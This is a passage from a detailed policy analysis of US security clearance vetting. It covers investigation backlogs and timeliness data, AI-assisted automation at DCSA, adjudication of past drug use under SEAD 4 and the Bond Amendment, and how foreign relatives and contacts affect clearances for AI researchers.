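Justin Overbaugh, then DCSA's acting director, told Congress in February 2026 that the investigation backlog peaked at 725,000 cases in April 2018, rose again to just over 290,000 in September 2024, and had dropped to about 100,000 by January 2026, the lowest ever (Overbaugh 2026, *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System*).

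The inventory has fallen since 2018, but by somewhat less than the council's figures indicate, because since early 2022 they have covered only initial investigations, while the older figures also included reinvestigations and other work. Continuous vetting, which replaced reinvestigations, creates its own follow-up investigations.

A new case has to compete with those already waiting, which is why the council watches the inventory for early signs of delay. DCSA conducted about 992,500 Secret-level, Top Secret-level and suitability investigations in fiscal 2025, according to Overbaugh's figures. At that rate, 100,000 waiting cases would take about 37 days to work through, and 290,000 would take about 107 days. This rate is an average over very different kinds of case, and a Top Secret investigation takes much more effort than most suitability checks.

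In the spring, DCSA expected the backlog to fall below 100,000 again by the end of September, and the Performance Accountability Council gave a year-end target of about 80,000. The backlog grew instead, as DCSA had to follow up more continuous vetting alerts and the military and other agencies sent in more requests, for mission-critical posts, seasonal hiring and upgraded positions. ClearanceJobs reports that demand for initial investigations, including from industry, had been high since February.

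The council's main report gives a backlog of 121,000 cases for April to June, but the supplement gives over 152,000. Both give 100,696 for the previous quarter, so the backlog grew by either about 20% or about 50%.

Different definitions could explain most of the gap. The supplement attributes the growth to continuous vetting follow-ups, which rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter. The main report may leave these out. If so, adding them to its 121,000 would give 148,000, close to the higher figure. But according to a note in the supplement, its totals cover only initial cases, which should exclude the follow-ups too. Neither document explains the difference.

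The council has also revised the series before. Jones found that, between two consecutive reports, it lowered the inventory for every quarter that both covered, by 8,000 to 32,000 cases, without giving a reason. This may be why its current chart shows 259,000 cases for the quarter that ended in September 2024, while Overbaugh's figure is over 290,000.

The same two documents also disagree on speed. The supplement reports that the time for Top Secret-level investigations fell "from 157 to 60 days", while the main report gives 67 days. The previous quarter's supplement contains the same phrase, so the council's staff probably forgot to update it. That oversight would not explain the Secret-level figure, which the staff changed from 44 to 40 days but which still differs from the main report's 49. The 67 and 49 are safer to use because they belong to a consistent quarterly series and the council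 considers the main report's measures the better guide to progress.

### How accurate the official times are

In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recalculated official timeliness statistics for April to June 2024 from the individual case records of seven agencies. Of the 42 statistics it checked, 36 were wrong, by between 1% and 63%. GAO chose the agencies to get a varied mix, so the error rate does not necessarily apply to the whole government.

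DCSA had caused 30 of the 36 errors by miscalculating the fastest 90% of cases. Under ODNI's instructions, DCSA should have removed the tenth of cases with the longest end-to-end times and averaged each phase over the remaining cases. Instead, it removed the slowest tenth separately for each phase. If an applicant had a quick investigation and a very slow adjudication, DCSA could count the investigation and leave out the adjudication. This made every phase look shorter than it was. The General Services Administration's average initiation time came out at 28 days instead of 36, and the Pentagon appeared to have met a goal for contractors' staff that it had missed.

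The mistake affected the timing data for 95% of the clearances completed across the government. DCSA made it for data from fiscal 2020 through September 2024, then corrected its method. The 2026 averages are therefore unaffected, but the phase averages for 2020 to 2024 are too low. The correction may explain part of any apparent slowdown between 2024 and 2025.

GAO also found that ODNI counted time only from when the applicant submitted the questionnaire. This left out the 3 to 10 days that people typically spent filling it in, and another 2 to 5 days if they had to correct it. ODNI planned to include this time from fiscal 2026. The council's definition of end-to-end time seems to include these days already, since the period starts when the agency begins to collect information, but it is unclear whether the agencies' 2026 data follow that definition. The 146-day projection could therefore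 be up to about two weeks too short.

GAO recommended that ODNI set up a proper process for checking the data agencies send it. ODNI did not explicitly accept or reject the recommendations. Small revisions continue. Jones found that the council had changed the Secret end-to-end time for October to December 2025 from 104 to 92 days without mentioning it. The 2026 figures are good enough to show that investigations have become much faster, but not precise enough for an institute to plan a start date around a difference of a week or two.

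### What makes a case slow

The council's quarterly figures do not separate applicants who have lived abroad or have foreign relatives from other applicants. The figures therefore do not show how many days time abroad or foreign relatives add, though it is fairly clear how each causes delay.

Living abroad slows the investigation. Suppose an American machine-learning researcher did a doctorate in Zurich and then worked in Singapore for two years. Investigators need to confirm where she lived and worked and find people who knew her there. They can often check an American address or employer within days. Abroad, they may depend on US officials stationed in the country, or on a foreign university or police force that has no duty to answer quickly, and one missing record can delay an otherwise finished case.

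Foreign relatives can add time to both the investigation and the decision. The investigator may have to ask about each relative's job, links to a government and contact with the applicant, and the adjudicator then has to weigh the answers. A case that needs this kind of judgement probably waits longer when DCSA's adjudicators concentrate on quickly closing cases with no issues to resolve, as they were doing in March 2026.

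Few cases go on to a formal dispute. The director of the Pentagon's hearings office told NISPPAC that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. When DCSA intends to refuse a contractor's employee, it drafts a statement of reasons, which the hearings office's lawyers review. They finish 95% of these reviews within 45 days. In one year they reviewed 1,024 statements and rejected 90 as factually or legally wrong. If an applicant contests a valid statement, the dispute adds further delay.

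If the agency requires a polygraph, the applicant has to wait for an examiner to be free, and may have to come back if the result is inconclusive. An AI tester whose post requires a polygraph can therefore expect to wait at least the average Top Secret time.

The same is true of a post that needs SCI, and Jones reports that there is no published figure for how long the extra approval takes. At the March meeting, industry representatives complained that the military departments had done nothing for over a year to fix inefficiencies in nominating people for SCI access. A Pentagon official replied that an Air Force pilot programme had cut processing times by 60–80%, saving about $100 million a year in lost working time, and promised to press for its use elsewhere. A cut that large suggests that much of the earlier delay was administrative and had little to do with how risky the applicants were.

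Mistakes on the form are a more ordinary cause of delay. If the investigating agency rejects an application because it is incomplete, has no fingerprints or asks for the wrong level of investigation, fixing the problem takes 12.5 days on average. The rejection rate was 2.9% in April to June 2026. Agencies also catch mistakes before they send the form on, and the rates they gave GAO ranged from 5% of applications at DCSA to 50% at the US Agency for International Development. A researcher who has moved often between universities and countries has more dates and addresses to get right, so careful preparation can save a couple of weeks.

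### The new computer system and automation

DCSA still relies on old computer systems for much of this work. Development of their intended replacement, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), began in 2016, after hackers stole vetting files and other sensitive information on more than 22 million people from the government's personnel agency. The Pentagon expected to finish NBIS in 2019.

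In its February 2026 testimony to Congress on DCSA, GAO said the Pentagon had spent $2.4 billion up to fiscal 2024 on building NBIS and keeping the old systems running, and expected to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. GAO judged the cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, which aims to finish development by the end of fiscal 2027. DCSA had not identified which chain of tasks determines the finish date, or how likely the various risks were to delay it. Officials replied that they build the software in small, flexible steps and that a fixed plan would constrain the work. Their reply is less convincing because they had committed in April 2025 to a schedule that met GAO's criteria, and the government has since postponed at least 46% of the related milestones. Overbaugh told the same hearing that previous leaders' accounts of progress had been "too rosy".

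The delay affects waiting times because the council is counting on NBIS to approve simple cases automatically, leaving adjudicators more time for difficult ones. A service called eVetting already does some of this by applying fixed rules to cases with little or no adverse information. It is now used by 39 agencies, and the target is 68. The council estimates that it gets people into moderate-risk public trust posts more than 20 days sooner. The service also has rules for Secret-level cases, but the council does not mention any for Top Secret ones.

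DCSA also wants to make the investigations themselves faster. In its June 2026 strategic plan, the agency aims to make virtual interviews the default and to have at least ten AI projects in full use, with measurable savings in time or money, by early 2027 (DCSA, 2026). It promises that "people will own every trust decision." In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an official described using AI for very small decisions and then passing the results to a human.

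The "months to hours" claim can apply only to parts of the process, since the average Top Secret-level investigation still took 82 days in the quarter when the article appeared. DCSA's investigations have become faster since 2025, but its figures do not show how much AI contributed, if anything. Software can sort records and spot missing answers quickly, and virtual interviews save investigators travel time, but neither will make a foreign university reply sooner. An AI researcher with a simple American history therefore stands to benefit more from automation than one who has lived in several countries.

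## How past drug use is judged

Past drug use rarely bars someone from a clearance for good, but no agency can grant one to a current user. Most applicants who have used drugs say they have stopped, so the adjudicator has to decide whether to believe them and whether enough time has passed.

### What Guideline H covers

Guideline H, the drug guideline in ODNI's *SEAD 4* (2017), gives two reasons for concern. Drugs can impair a person physically or mentally, and illegal use casts doubt on whether the person will follow laws and rules. The second reason applies even to someone who took a drug once, at home, with no ill effects.

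Any misuse of a drug can disqualify an applicant, as can a positive test, possession, buying or selling, a diagnosis of substance use disorder, or failure to finish prescribed treatment. The guideline also lists drug use while holding a clearance or a sensitive position, and a stated intention to continue using drugs.

An applicant can answer the concern by showing that the use was so long ago, so infrequent or in such unusual circumstances that it is unlikely to happen again. The applicant can also admit the problem and establish a pattern of abstinence. It helps to have dropped drug-using friends, avoided the places where the use happened, and signed a statement accepting that any future use is grounds for losing the clearance. Completing a treatment programme can also count if a medical professional gives a good prognosis.

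SEAD 4 doesn't specify how many months must have passed since an applicant last used drugs, or how many uses are too many. Suppose two engineers have each taken cocaine three times, one at university nine years ago and the other this spring with friends she still sees every weekend. The first has a good chance of approval, but the second can offer little except a promise not to use drugs again.

DCSA can also approve an applicant with a drug history on conditions, such as extra monitoring. According to Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, the applicant has 20 days to respond, or the case closes without a decision.

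### The ban on current users

Congress passed the Bond Amendment in January 2008. The amendment, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, forbids agency heads to grant or renew a clearance for "an unlawful user of a controlled substance or an addict". The ban on current users applies to every level of clearance. The amendment's other restrictions, such as the one on people who have spent at least a year in prison, apply only to SCI, special access programs and Restricted Data, and agencies can waive them. SEAD 4 forbids waivers for current drug users, even those with scarce skills.

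It is hard to determine when someone stops being a current user, because the statute defines "controlled substance" but not "unlawful user". In the Department of Energy's *PSH-25-0029* (2025), the local security office invoked the ban because the person had admitted in June 2024 to using cocaine twice between March and May of that year. Two uses were enough to raise the issue because they were so recent.

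Clearance lawyers use 12 months of abstinence as a rule of thumb for applicants. ClearanceJobs' *Marijuana and clearance suitability* (2022) cites one, Bigley, who treats it as the standard. Some agencies have stricter hiring rules. The FBI's, as revised in 2021, require a year without marijuana and ten years without most other illegal drugs. A researcher who took MDMA four years ago could therefore be rejected by the FBI but still have a reasonable case for a clearance elsewhere.

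### Marijuana after the 2026 changes

State legalisation does not help an applicant, because adjudicators apply federal law. A Californian who shops at a licensed dispensary has bought and possessed a controlled substance, and Guideline H lists both acts. The Director of National Intelligence addressed this in *Adherence to Federal Laws Prohibiting Marijuana Use* (2014), after agencies asked what the new state laws meant for clearances.

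Avril Haines, a later Director of National Intelligence, softened the treatment of past use in a memo of 21 December 2021. *Government Executive* summed up the memo's position in the title of a 2022 article, *Marijuana Use 'Remains Relevant, But Not Determinative' for Security Clearances*. The memo also encouraged agencies to tell applicants to stop using marijuana once they sign the questionnaire.

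In *Director of national intelligence gives clarification on marijuana issues and clearance holders* (2022), ClearanceJobs interpreted the memo as removing the older expectation of one to two years of abstinence. This does not quite contradict Bigley. The memo stops adjudicators from treating past use as decisive, but applicants still have to show that they have stopped, and a year without marijuana is better evidence of that than six weeks.

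In April 2026, the Justice Department (2026) moved some marijuana products from Schedule I, the most restrictive category of controlled substances, to Schedule III. The change applies only to products approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and products covered by a state medical marijuana licence. National Law Review's *DOJ Orders Immediate Reclassification of Medical Marijuana Products* (2026) notes that the order did not legalise recreational use.

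Whether to move the rest of marijuana to Schedule III was still in dispute in November, when the Drug Enforcement Administration filed its final brief in the hearing (Angell, 2026, *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*). Opponents are also asking a federal appeals court to reverse the April order. Legal 500's *The Week In Weed* (2026) gives 19 February 2027 as the proposed date for final briefs, so a ruling is some way off.

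Even full rescheduling would not help recreational users, because the Bond Amendment covers unlawful use of drugs on any of the five schedules. Medical users have a better argument, but they probably could not safely rely on it. A clearance lawyer writing in Federal News Network's *What the executive order on marijuana reclassification means for security clearance holders* (2026) thought that Schedule III status could allow use with a valid prescription. In May, however, the Transportation Department told the employers it regulates that a state medical marijuana card does not excuse a positive test. According to National Law Review's *DOT Stance Firm* (2026), the department reasoned that nobody can legally prescribe dispensary marijuana because it lacks FDA approval. The department's position does not bind clearance adjudicators, but they could easily reason the same way.

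### Psychedelics and study drugs

LSD, psilocybin, DMT and MDMA are all in Schedule I, and the 2021 memo gives them no special treatment. For a single psilocybin trip, an adjudicator considers when it happened, the circumstances and the chance of another. SEAD 4's guideline on personal conduct lists activity abroad that is legal there but illegal in the United States among the things that could expose someone to pressure, so a researcher who tried psilocybin truffles in Amsterdam after a conference would need to explain that too. Ketamine, by contrast, is in Schedule III, and a doctor can prescribe it.

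Prescription stimulants such as Adderall raise no concern under Guideline H for a patient who takes them as directed, but a student who uses a friend's pills to finish a thesis has misused a controlled substance. SEAD 4's mitigating condition for prescription drug abuse covers only drugs prescribed during a severe or prolonged illness, so the former student would have to rely on how long ago and how rarely the misuse occurred.

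### Four cases

An applicant can be refused a clearance over small amounts of drugs. The applicant in *16-02558* (Harvey, 2017) had used marijuana four or five times between 2006 and 2009 and once in 2014. That alone might not have led to a refusal. But in August 2014 he stole and took two or three hydrocodone pills, and in December he did the same with oxycodone, both times while holding a clearance. The administrative judge accepted his answer to the concern about personal conduct but refused him because of his drug use, about two and a half years after he last took the pills. The theft and the fact that he held a clearance at the time probably mattered more than the amount he took.

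Using an illegal drug while holding a clearance is much harder to excuse than using one before getting it. In one case at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, the Pentagon's adjudicators had given a man a Secret clearance in February 2020, apparently knowing that he had used marijuana in earlier years. When he applied for Top Secret that December, he reported that he had kept using it until September, very rarely, to help him sleep. He was open about it and said he would not use it again, but using it while cleared had put his clearance at risk.

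The Department of Energy's cases are closer to AI testing because, according to Jones, they come from the national laboratories. In the Department of Energy's *PSH-26-0029* (2026), the local security office found someone ineligible after a positive marijuana test, citing the test, drug use while holding a clearance, and the Bond Amendment. Such a finding is not always final. In PSH-20-0020, a 2020 case included in the Department of Energy's *Security cases*, drug use was the only ground and the person got their clearance back.

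### How often drug use leads to refusal

Nobody publishes a current rate of clearance refusals for drug use. The only breakdown of actual refusals by reason comes from a 2017 Defense Department letter to Congress, which Jones analyses. It covers 486 contractor employees.

| Ground | Refusals citing it | Share of the 486 |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | 378 | 78% |
| Personal conduct | 102 | 21% |
| Drug use | 66 | 14% |
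| Criminal conduct | 63 | 13% |
| Foreign influence | 33 | 7% |
| Foreign preference | 23 | 5% |
| Alcohol | 21 | 4% |
| Sexual behavior | 3 | under 1% |
| Psychological conditions | 2 | under 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some refusals cited several grounds. The letter covers only part of 2017 and only people who had received an interim decision between 2014 and 2016, so it is a poor guide to applicants in general. AI researchers earn well, so fewer of them may be refused over debts. Drug use could then account for a larger share of their refusals even if they were refused no more often.

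Overall, the Defense Department rarely refuses clearances. In fiscal 2021 its adjudicators closed 836,461 cases and recorded 1,810 refusals and revocations, or 0.22%, though the total includes suitability decisions and other work. Intelligence agencies have reported much higher rates. In fiscal 2015 the CIA refused 8.5% of initial applicants and the National Security Agency 6.1%, compared with 0.1% at the FBI. The FBI's rate is low partly because the bureau can reject applicants at the suitability stage, which does not count as refusing a clearance, so applicants who break its marijuana rule may never appear in the clearance statistics.

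Drug cases have become more common since 2017. They more than doubled in 2022 among the appeals that the Pentagon's hearings office published, according to ClearanceJobs' *Top causes of clearance denial and revocation in 2022* (2023). Government Executive's *Honesty is always the best policy, but it isn't a silver bullet* (2024) reports a further rise of 36% in 2023. The total number of published cases rose only from 943 to 950 that year, so a general increase in appeals cannot explain the rise in drug cases.

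The number of drug cases then held steady in 2025, according to Hakamaa, a former background investigator who reviews these cases every year. He also writes that total appeals fell by a quarter that year, which is hard to reconcile with his own counts of 624 published cases for 2024 and 627 for 2025. None of these sources gives separate figures for AI researchers or other technical staff.

### Delay

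Official timeliness figures do not list applicants with a drug history separately, but the dates in published decisions give some idea of how long a contested case can take. The table uses four refusals that administrative judges issued from May to August 2026: *ISCR Case No. 25-01513* (Hyams, 2026), *ISCR Case No. 25-00953* (Foreman, 2026), *ISCR Case No. 25-00933* (Nagel, 2026) and *ISCR Case No. 25-00416* (Harvey, 2026).

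| Judge | Months from application to statement of reasons | Months from application to decision | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyams | 7½ | 12½ | Drugs, personal conduct |
| Foreman | – | 20 | Drugs |
| Nagel | 39½ | 46½ | Personal conduct, alcohol, criminal conduct |
| Harvey | 48 | 60½ | Drugs, criminal conduct |

All four applicants contested a refusal and lost, and most had other problems, so they are not typical. Even so, in the two longest cases the applicants spent most of the time waiting for the statement of reasons, before they had anything to contest. Delay can also help an applicant by lengthening the period of abstinence. Nagel's applicant, who applied in 2022, overcame the drug concern but lost on the other grounds.

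### People who never apply

The rule may deter more people from applying than it disqualifies. In a report on calling up AI experts in a crisis, the Institute for Law & AI argues that drug standards may disqualify or discourage candidates from places like Silicon Valley, where it says drug use is more common. The claim is plausible, but surveys support it only indirectly.

*Hashing It Out* (Endres et al., 2022) surveyed 803 software developers and found that 35% had tried programming while using cannabis and 18% did so at least once a month. The respondents were volunteers, and cannabis users may have been more likely to take part. If the monthly rate among AI engineers is close to 18%, a sizeable minority would have to stop using cannabis well before applying for a clearance.

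In a 2023 poll of about 900 people by ClearanceJobs and the Intelligence and National Security Foundation, 30% of those aged 18 to 30 said they had declined to apply for federal jobs, or had withdrawn, because of the marijuana rules for clearances. Some of them might have turned down government work anyway. The poll did not single out AI researchers, and the number who stay away because of drug rules is unknown.

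### The case for the rule, and for telling the truth

Government Executive (2022) lists three security worries about drug users, none of which depends on drugs being immoral: they may let something slip while intoxicated, they may take other risks when sober, and dependence may affect them. The first two apply equally to heavy drinkers. SEAD 4 has a guideline for alcohol, but it does not treat an ordinary drinker as a problem. Marijuana differs from beer mainly in its legal status. People who handle secrets have to follow many rules that seem pointless, so the government has reason to worry about someone who decides which federal laws to obey. That argument is stronger against someone who used drugs after getting a clearance than against a 20-year-old who did what most of their friends were doing.

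Drug use is also a weaker sign of bad character when it is common. Henderson (2019) cites a 2003 survey in which about 60% of Americans aged 19 to 30 had ever used an illegal drug. Excluding all of them would leave far fewer young scientists to choose from, which is one reason to consider how recently someone used drugs rather than whether they ever did.

Lying about drug use is usually worse for the applicant than the use itself. Past use matters less every year, but a false answer on the questionnaire is new misconduct and a federal crime. It also ruins the applicant's best defence, a promise not to use drugs again, because an adjudicator who has caught the applicant lying has little reason to believe it. On Standard Form 86, applicants are asked about drug use in the previous seven years, and the government promises not to use truthful answers to that section as evidence in a criminal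 case. ClearanceJobs (2024) describes applicants who would probably have got their clearances if they had been honest.

An applicant who has left something out can limit the damage by correcting the omission promptly, before an investigator raises it. Honesty does not guarantee approval, though. In *ISCR Case No. 23-00597*, Wesley (2024) settled the personal conduct concerns in the applicant's favour but refused the clearance over drugs.

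Reformers want past drug use to count for less. The Institute for Law & AI suggests shorter look-back periods, or more waivers for experts who pose little risk. A bill from two members of Congress, Jamie Raskin and Zachary Nunn, would go further by stopping agencies from refusing people jobs or clearances over past marijuana use (Angell, September 2026, *People Couldn't Be Denied Federal Jobs Or Security Clearances*).

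Defenders of the present rule can reply that SEAD 4 already lets adjudicators approve people with old or minor drug use, and that a shorter period of abstinence gives them less evidence that someone has stopped. Waivers for scarce experts also look unfair to a guard or a clerk with the same history. Neither proposal would help a researcher who still uses marijuana unless Congress also changed the Bond Amendment. A simpler reform would be for every agency to publish the period of abstinence it expects. Researchers who now assume that a year of past drug use rules them out could then see when it would be worth applying.

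## How foreign relatives, contacts and money are judged

A close relative abroad can count against an applicant for as long as the relative lives there, whereas past drug use matters less every year. In *ISCR Case No. 16-03625*, Lynch (2018) refused a clearance to a man who had come to the United States from China in 1985 and had been a citizen for about twenty years. He was in frequent contact with his father and two sisters in China and visited them almost every year. Naturalised AI researchers often have similar family ties, and an academic career can add foreign co-authors, employers and funders.

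### Allegiance, influence and preference

Guideline A, on allegiance, rarely affects people with foreign relatives. Under SEAD 4 there is "no positive test for allegiance", so adjudicators look for warning signs such as support for sabotage, espionage or terrorism, and having a parent in China is not one of these.

Guideline B, on foreign influence, matters most. It covers divided loyalties and the risk that someone could manipulate or pressure a loyal person into helping a foreign interest. Contact with a foreign relative, friend or colleague can disqualify an applicant if it creates a "heightened risk" of such manipulation or pressure. Adjudicators also consider the country, including whether it is known to target Americans for secrets or is associated with terrorism.

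An applicant can answer the concern in several ways:

- The relatives' country and positions make it unlikely that the applicant will ever have to choose between them and the United States.
- The applicant's ties to the United States are so deep that the choice would be easy.
- The contact is casual and infrequent.
- The foreign money or property is too small, or too routine, to give anyone a hold over the applicant.

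Guideline C, on foreign preference, covers the applicant's actions, such as taking a job with a foreign government or serving its interests against those of the United States. According to ClearanceJobs (2017), the only major change when SEAD 4 replaced the previous rules was to this guideline. Previously, merely exercising the rights of a foreign citizenship could disqualify an applicant.

### What people have to disclose

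On Standard Form 86, applicants list their close relatives, wherever they live, along with foreign travel, foreign financial interests and professional work for foreign organisations. They must also list any other foreign national with whom they have had "close and/or continuing contact" in the past seven years and share a bond of affection, influence, common interests or obligation. A former supervisor in Zurich who still co-writes papers with the applicant probably belongs on the list, but someone the applicant met once at a conference poster does not. ClearanceJobs' *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed* (2019) calls the test "somewhat subjective" and adds that some intelligence agencies use extra forms that cover even passive social media connections.

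ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017), or SEAD 3, requires people to keep reporting foreign travel and contacts after they are cleared. They must submit an itinerary for private foreign travel and normally wait for permission before they go. They must report any continuing relationship with a foreign national that involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy, whether in person or online. They must also report any contact with a foreign national in which they exchange personal information, although the directive exempts "limited or casual public contact". Read literally, these last two provisions leave it unclear whether a cleared person must report swapping phone numbers with a Canadian at a workshop.

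SEAD 3 defines a foreign national as anyone who is not a US citizen or national, so the duty to report foreign contacts also covers foreign friends who live in the United States. A cleared tester who shares a flat with an Indian doctoral student in Pittsburgh may have as much to report as one with a friend in Delhi. The table shows how the duty grows with the level of clearance.

| What to report under SEAD 3 | Secret or L | Top Secret or Q |
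|---|---|---|
| Private foreign travel | Yes | Yes |
| Continuing close contact with a foreign national | Yes | Yes |
| Applying for foreign citizenship, or holding a foreign passport | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign bank accounts, property or direct involvement in a foreign business | No | Yes |
| Voting in a foreign election | No | Yes |
| Marriage, a new cohabitant, or a foreign roommate for over 30 days | No | Yes |

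Agencies can add to these requirements. Someone with a Secret clearance who marries a foreigner still has to report the relationship as a close contact. Contractors' staff have had to follow the same rules since February 2021. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* puts their number at more than a million, at 12,000 sites, and acknowledges that individual travel reports burden companies' security offices.

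### The rules applied to an AI research career

**Parents and siblings.** Judges presume that people care about their immediate family, so the applicant has to explain why the relationship is safe. Contact every two or three months counts as frequent. The applicant's case is stronger if the relatives do not work for their government or depend on it, and stronger still if they have moved to the United States.

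**A foreign spouse.** Judges also presume that applicants care about their spouse's parents. Matchinski (2022) refused a man a clearance over his wife's family ties to China. Yet in a case at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, a woman remained eligible for cleared work even though her parents-in-law in China had once worked for the Chinese military, because the judge found her US ties strong enough. The government can appeal an approval. In another case at the same office, it alleged that a man's Chinese wife had worked for the Chinese government, and it appealed after a judge cleared him in December 2025.

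**Co-authors abroad.** Openly published work with a foreign colleague is fairly easy to defend, since little about it is secret. The concern grows if the colleague works for a military institute, asks for unpublished results or becomes a close friend. The Pentagon takes a similar approach when it funds unclassified research. Sternstein (2026) explains in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* that co-authorship with a scientist in China is not enough by itself to make an American researcher lose the funding.

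A past postdoctoral job at a foreign university can count as work for a foreign government, because many universities are state institutions. The job matters less if it ended before the person became a US citizen. Goldstein cleared a man who had served in Taiwan's military and worked for its government before he emigrated, even though he was still eligible for a Taiwanese pension of $60 a month. A current appointment with a salary and duties is harder to excuse.

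**Foreign grants and talent programmes.** A finished, declared grant from a Swiss research council is unlikely to cause much trouble. A Chinese talent programme that pays a researcher to bring know-how to China raises an obvious conflict of interest under Guideline B of SEAD 4, and the guideline on outside activities may also apply. Hiding the arrangement makes the problem much worse. In 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to federal investigators about his part in China's Thousand Talents programme.

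Adjudicators consider both the value of an applicant's foreign shares and property and the proportion of her wealth they represent. An engineer with a few hundred shares in a listed Canadian company is unlikely to have trouble, but one whose savings are mostly unsold stock in a Chinese AI start-up has a real problem until she sells. Mendez (2018), in *ISCR Case No. 17-02359*, refused a clearance to an applicant who owned an apartment in China and had family there.

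### Two engineers with families in China

*ISCR Case No. 25-01093* (Harvey, 2026) concerns an engineer who came to the United States as a student in 2006, finished a doctorate in mechanical engineering in 2010 and became a citizen in 2022. His wife and three daughters are also citizens. A government contractor hired him in 2024, and his supervisor described him as one of its top employees. The Chinese government had never employed him, and he had no property or bank account in China.

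The engineer's parents still lived in China. His mother had retired from the front desk of a local hospital, and his father, a former clerk at a government agency, had stopped work in 2007 and later had a stroke. The engineer spoke or texted with them once or twice a week, mostly about health, food and family, and had visited China four times since 2018.

Harvey accepted that the engineer had strong ties to the United States and did not question his loyalty. He refused the clearance because China might pressure the engineer's parents, for instance by stopping a pension, to coerce their son. The Pentagon's Appeal Board, which reviews these judges' decisions, places a "very heavy burden" on applicants with relatives in a hostile country, and the engineer had not met it. His parents' obscurity did not help his case, because the board has held that obscurity is a poor guide to the risk.

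His parents-in-law were also Chinese citizens, but Harvey found that they posed no remaining concern because they had become US permanent residents and now lived with his wife. So the clearest difference between the two couples was where they lived, which the engineer could do little about. Phoning his parents less often during the clearance process would have helped him little, because the Appeal Board gives little credit for contact reduced during that time.

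A second engineer got his clearance despite having more relatives under Chinese rule. According to JAG Defense's *Applicant's Reputable Honesty Results in Security Clearance*, a law firm's case summary, his parents and brother lived in Hong Kong, and a sister, a sister-in-law and both parents-in-law lived in mainland China. He had also worked for a Chinese university. The judge relied on the couple's US ties, the engineer's reputation for honesty and the Chinese government's persecution of the family. The persecution is the unusual factor, since it gave him a personal reason not to help Beijing, though it arguably also showed that Beijing was willing to hurt his relatives.

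The summary is undated and comes from a firm that wants to attract clients, so it is weaker evidence than a published decision. The Appeal Board may also have made such a result less likely in 2019, when it overturned a clearance for a woman with relatives in Hong Kong because the judge had underestimated the threat from China. Harvey quotes that case at length.

Other applicants with Chinese relatives have gained or kept clearances without a history of persecution. In *ISCR Case No. 17-01420*, Leonard (2019) ruled for a Chinese-born woman whose clearance the Pentagon wanted to revoke, nineteen years after she became a citizen. In a Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (2014) case, a Chinese-born contractor with a US doctorate got his clearance soon after naturalising in 1999 and worked on classified projects for about 15 years. Published cases also understate how often such applicants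 succeed, because the easy approvals never reach a judge.

### How the country changes the burden

The professor in *ISCR Case No. 25-00122* (Hale, 2026) appeared to have more foreign ties than Harvey's engineer. He was born in Spain and became a US citizen in 2014. He taught at a leading American university and worked on semiconductor electronics. He had sat on advisory boards linked to the Spanish government, advised two Spanish companies, and co-owned two American companies with Chinese former doctoral students. He also kept his Spanish passport and saw his parents in Spain about twice a year.

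Hale granted the clearance. The government had offered no evidence about Spain, and he found that the country posed a low risk. One of the two Chinese former students had left the first company, and the other had cut the professor's stake in the second company from 30% to 5%. The professor resigned from two Spanish boards on 1 April 2026, after his hearing but before the judge closed the record.

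That late resignation counted in his favour because the guideline on outside activities gives credit for quitting an activity after a warning. Guideline B offers no equivalent for family ties, which a person can't resign from. The rules are therefore more lenient about ties people chose than about ties they were born with. This seems backwards as a judgement of character, but it makes more sense if the only question is how much leverage a foreign government still has.

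The country where an applicant's relatives live can matter more than the applicant's own citizenship history. Garcia found that the government had not shown foreign preference in an applicant's use of a Canadian passport, but still refused the clearance because of family in China. A country's good relations with the US do not guarantee a clearance either. Taiwan is a US partner, and Goldstein's applicant succeeded despite having relatives there, but in February 2026 the Appeal Board overturned a clearance for someone else with ties to Taiwan.

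An applicant with parents in India would probably face a heavier burden than one with parents in Spain, but a lighter one than one with parents in China. The very heavy burden applies to countries whose policies consistently threaten US security, and it would be hard to argue that India's do. An adjudicator could still raise concerns about terrorism or spying for commercial secrets. As Hale notes, friendly countries have also spied on the United States, especially in scientific and technical fields.

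### Do foreign ties predict espionage?

The government's best evidence comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, a Pentagon unit that keeps records on Americans caught spying since 1947. Its researcher Katherine Herbig covered 173 people in a 2008 study and 209 in a 2017 update. In the 2008 study, people who began spying after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalised citizens and to have foreign relatives, friends or business links. About a third of the newer group were naturalised, and over half had relatives or close friends abroad.

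These figures do not show how much foreign ties raise the risk, because that depends on how common the ties are among cleared people who never spied. Suppose half of all spies have close foreign ties. If 10% of cleared people have them too, those people are nine times as likely to spy as everyone else:

(0.5 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 0.9) = 9.

If 40% of cleared people have such ties, the ratio falls to 1.5. There seems to be no official figure for that share.

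Even at the higher ratio, the risk from any one person would be very small. The 209 known spies average about three a year. If half of them had foreign ties, and 400,000 of the roughly four million cleared people did, about one in 270,000 cleared people with such ties would turn out to be a spy each year. Many spies may never have been caught, but even ten times as many would raise the rate to only one in 27,000. Anyone defending a strict rule therefore has to argue from how much damage one spy can do.

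Selection bias also affects these studies. Because of the citizenship rule, mostly citizens had access and could be caught, so the studies cannot compare citizens with foreigners. Adjudicators had also turned away many applicants with relatives in hostile countries, and those they approved were presumably the safest, which makes foreign ties look less dangerous than they are. But counterintelligence officers probably watch people with foreign ties more closely and catch more of them, which would make those ties look more dangerous.

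Another statistic often comes up in clearance hearings. About 80% of federal economic espionage prosecutions allege conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, according to the government's submission to Harvey. This is good evidence that China wants American technology, but poor evidence about people with Chinese parents, because it is based on who would benefit, not on who the defendants were, and it depends partly on where prosecutors looked.

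### Protecting secrets and keeping researchers

AI is a target for espionage. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Ding, a Chinese national, had secretly worked with Chinese technology companies and started one of his own. The case did not involve a clearance, but a check on his business ties would have revealed more than a list of his relatives.

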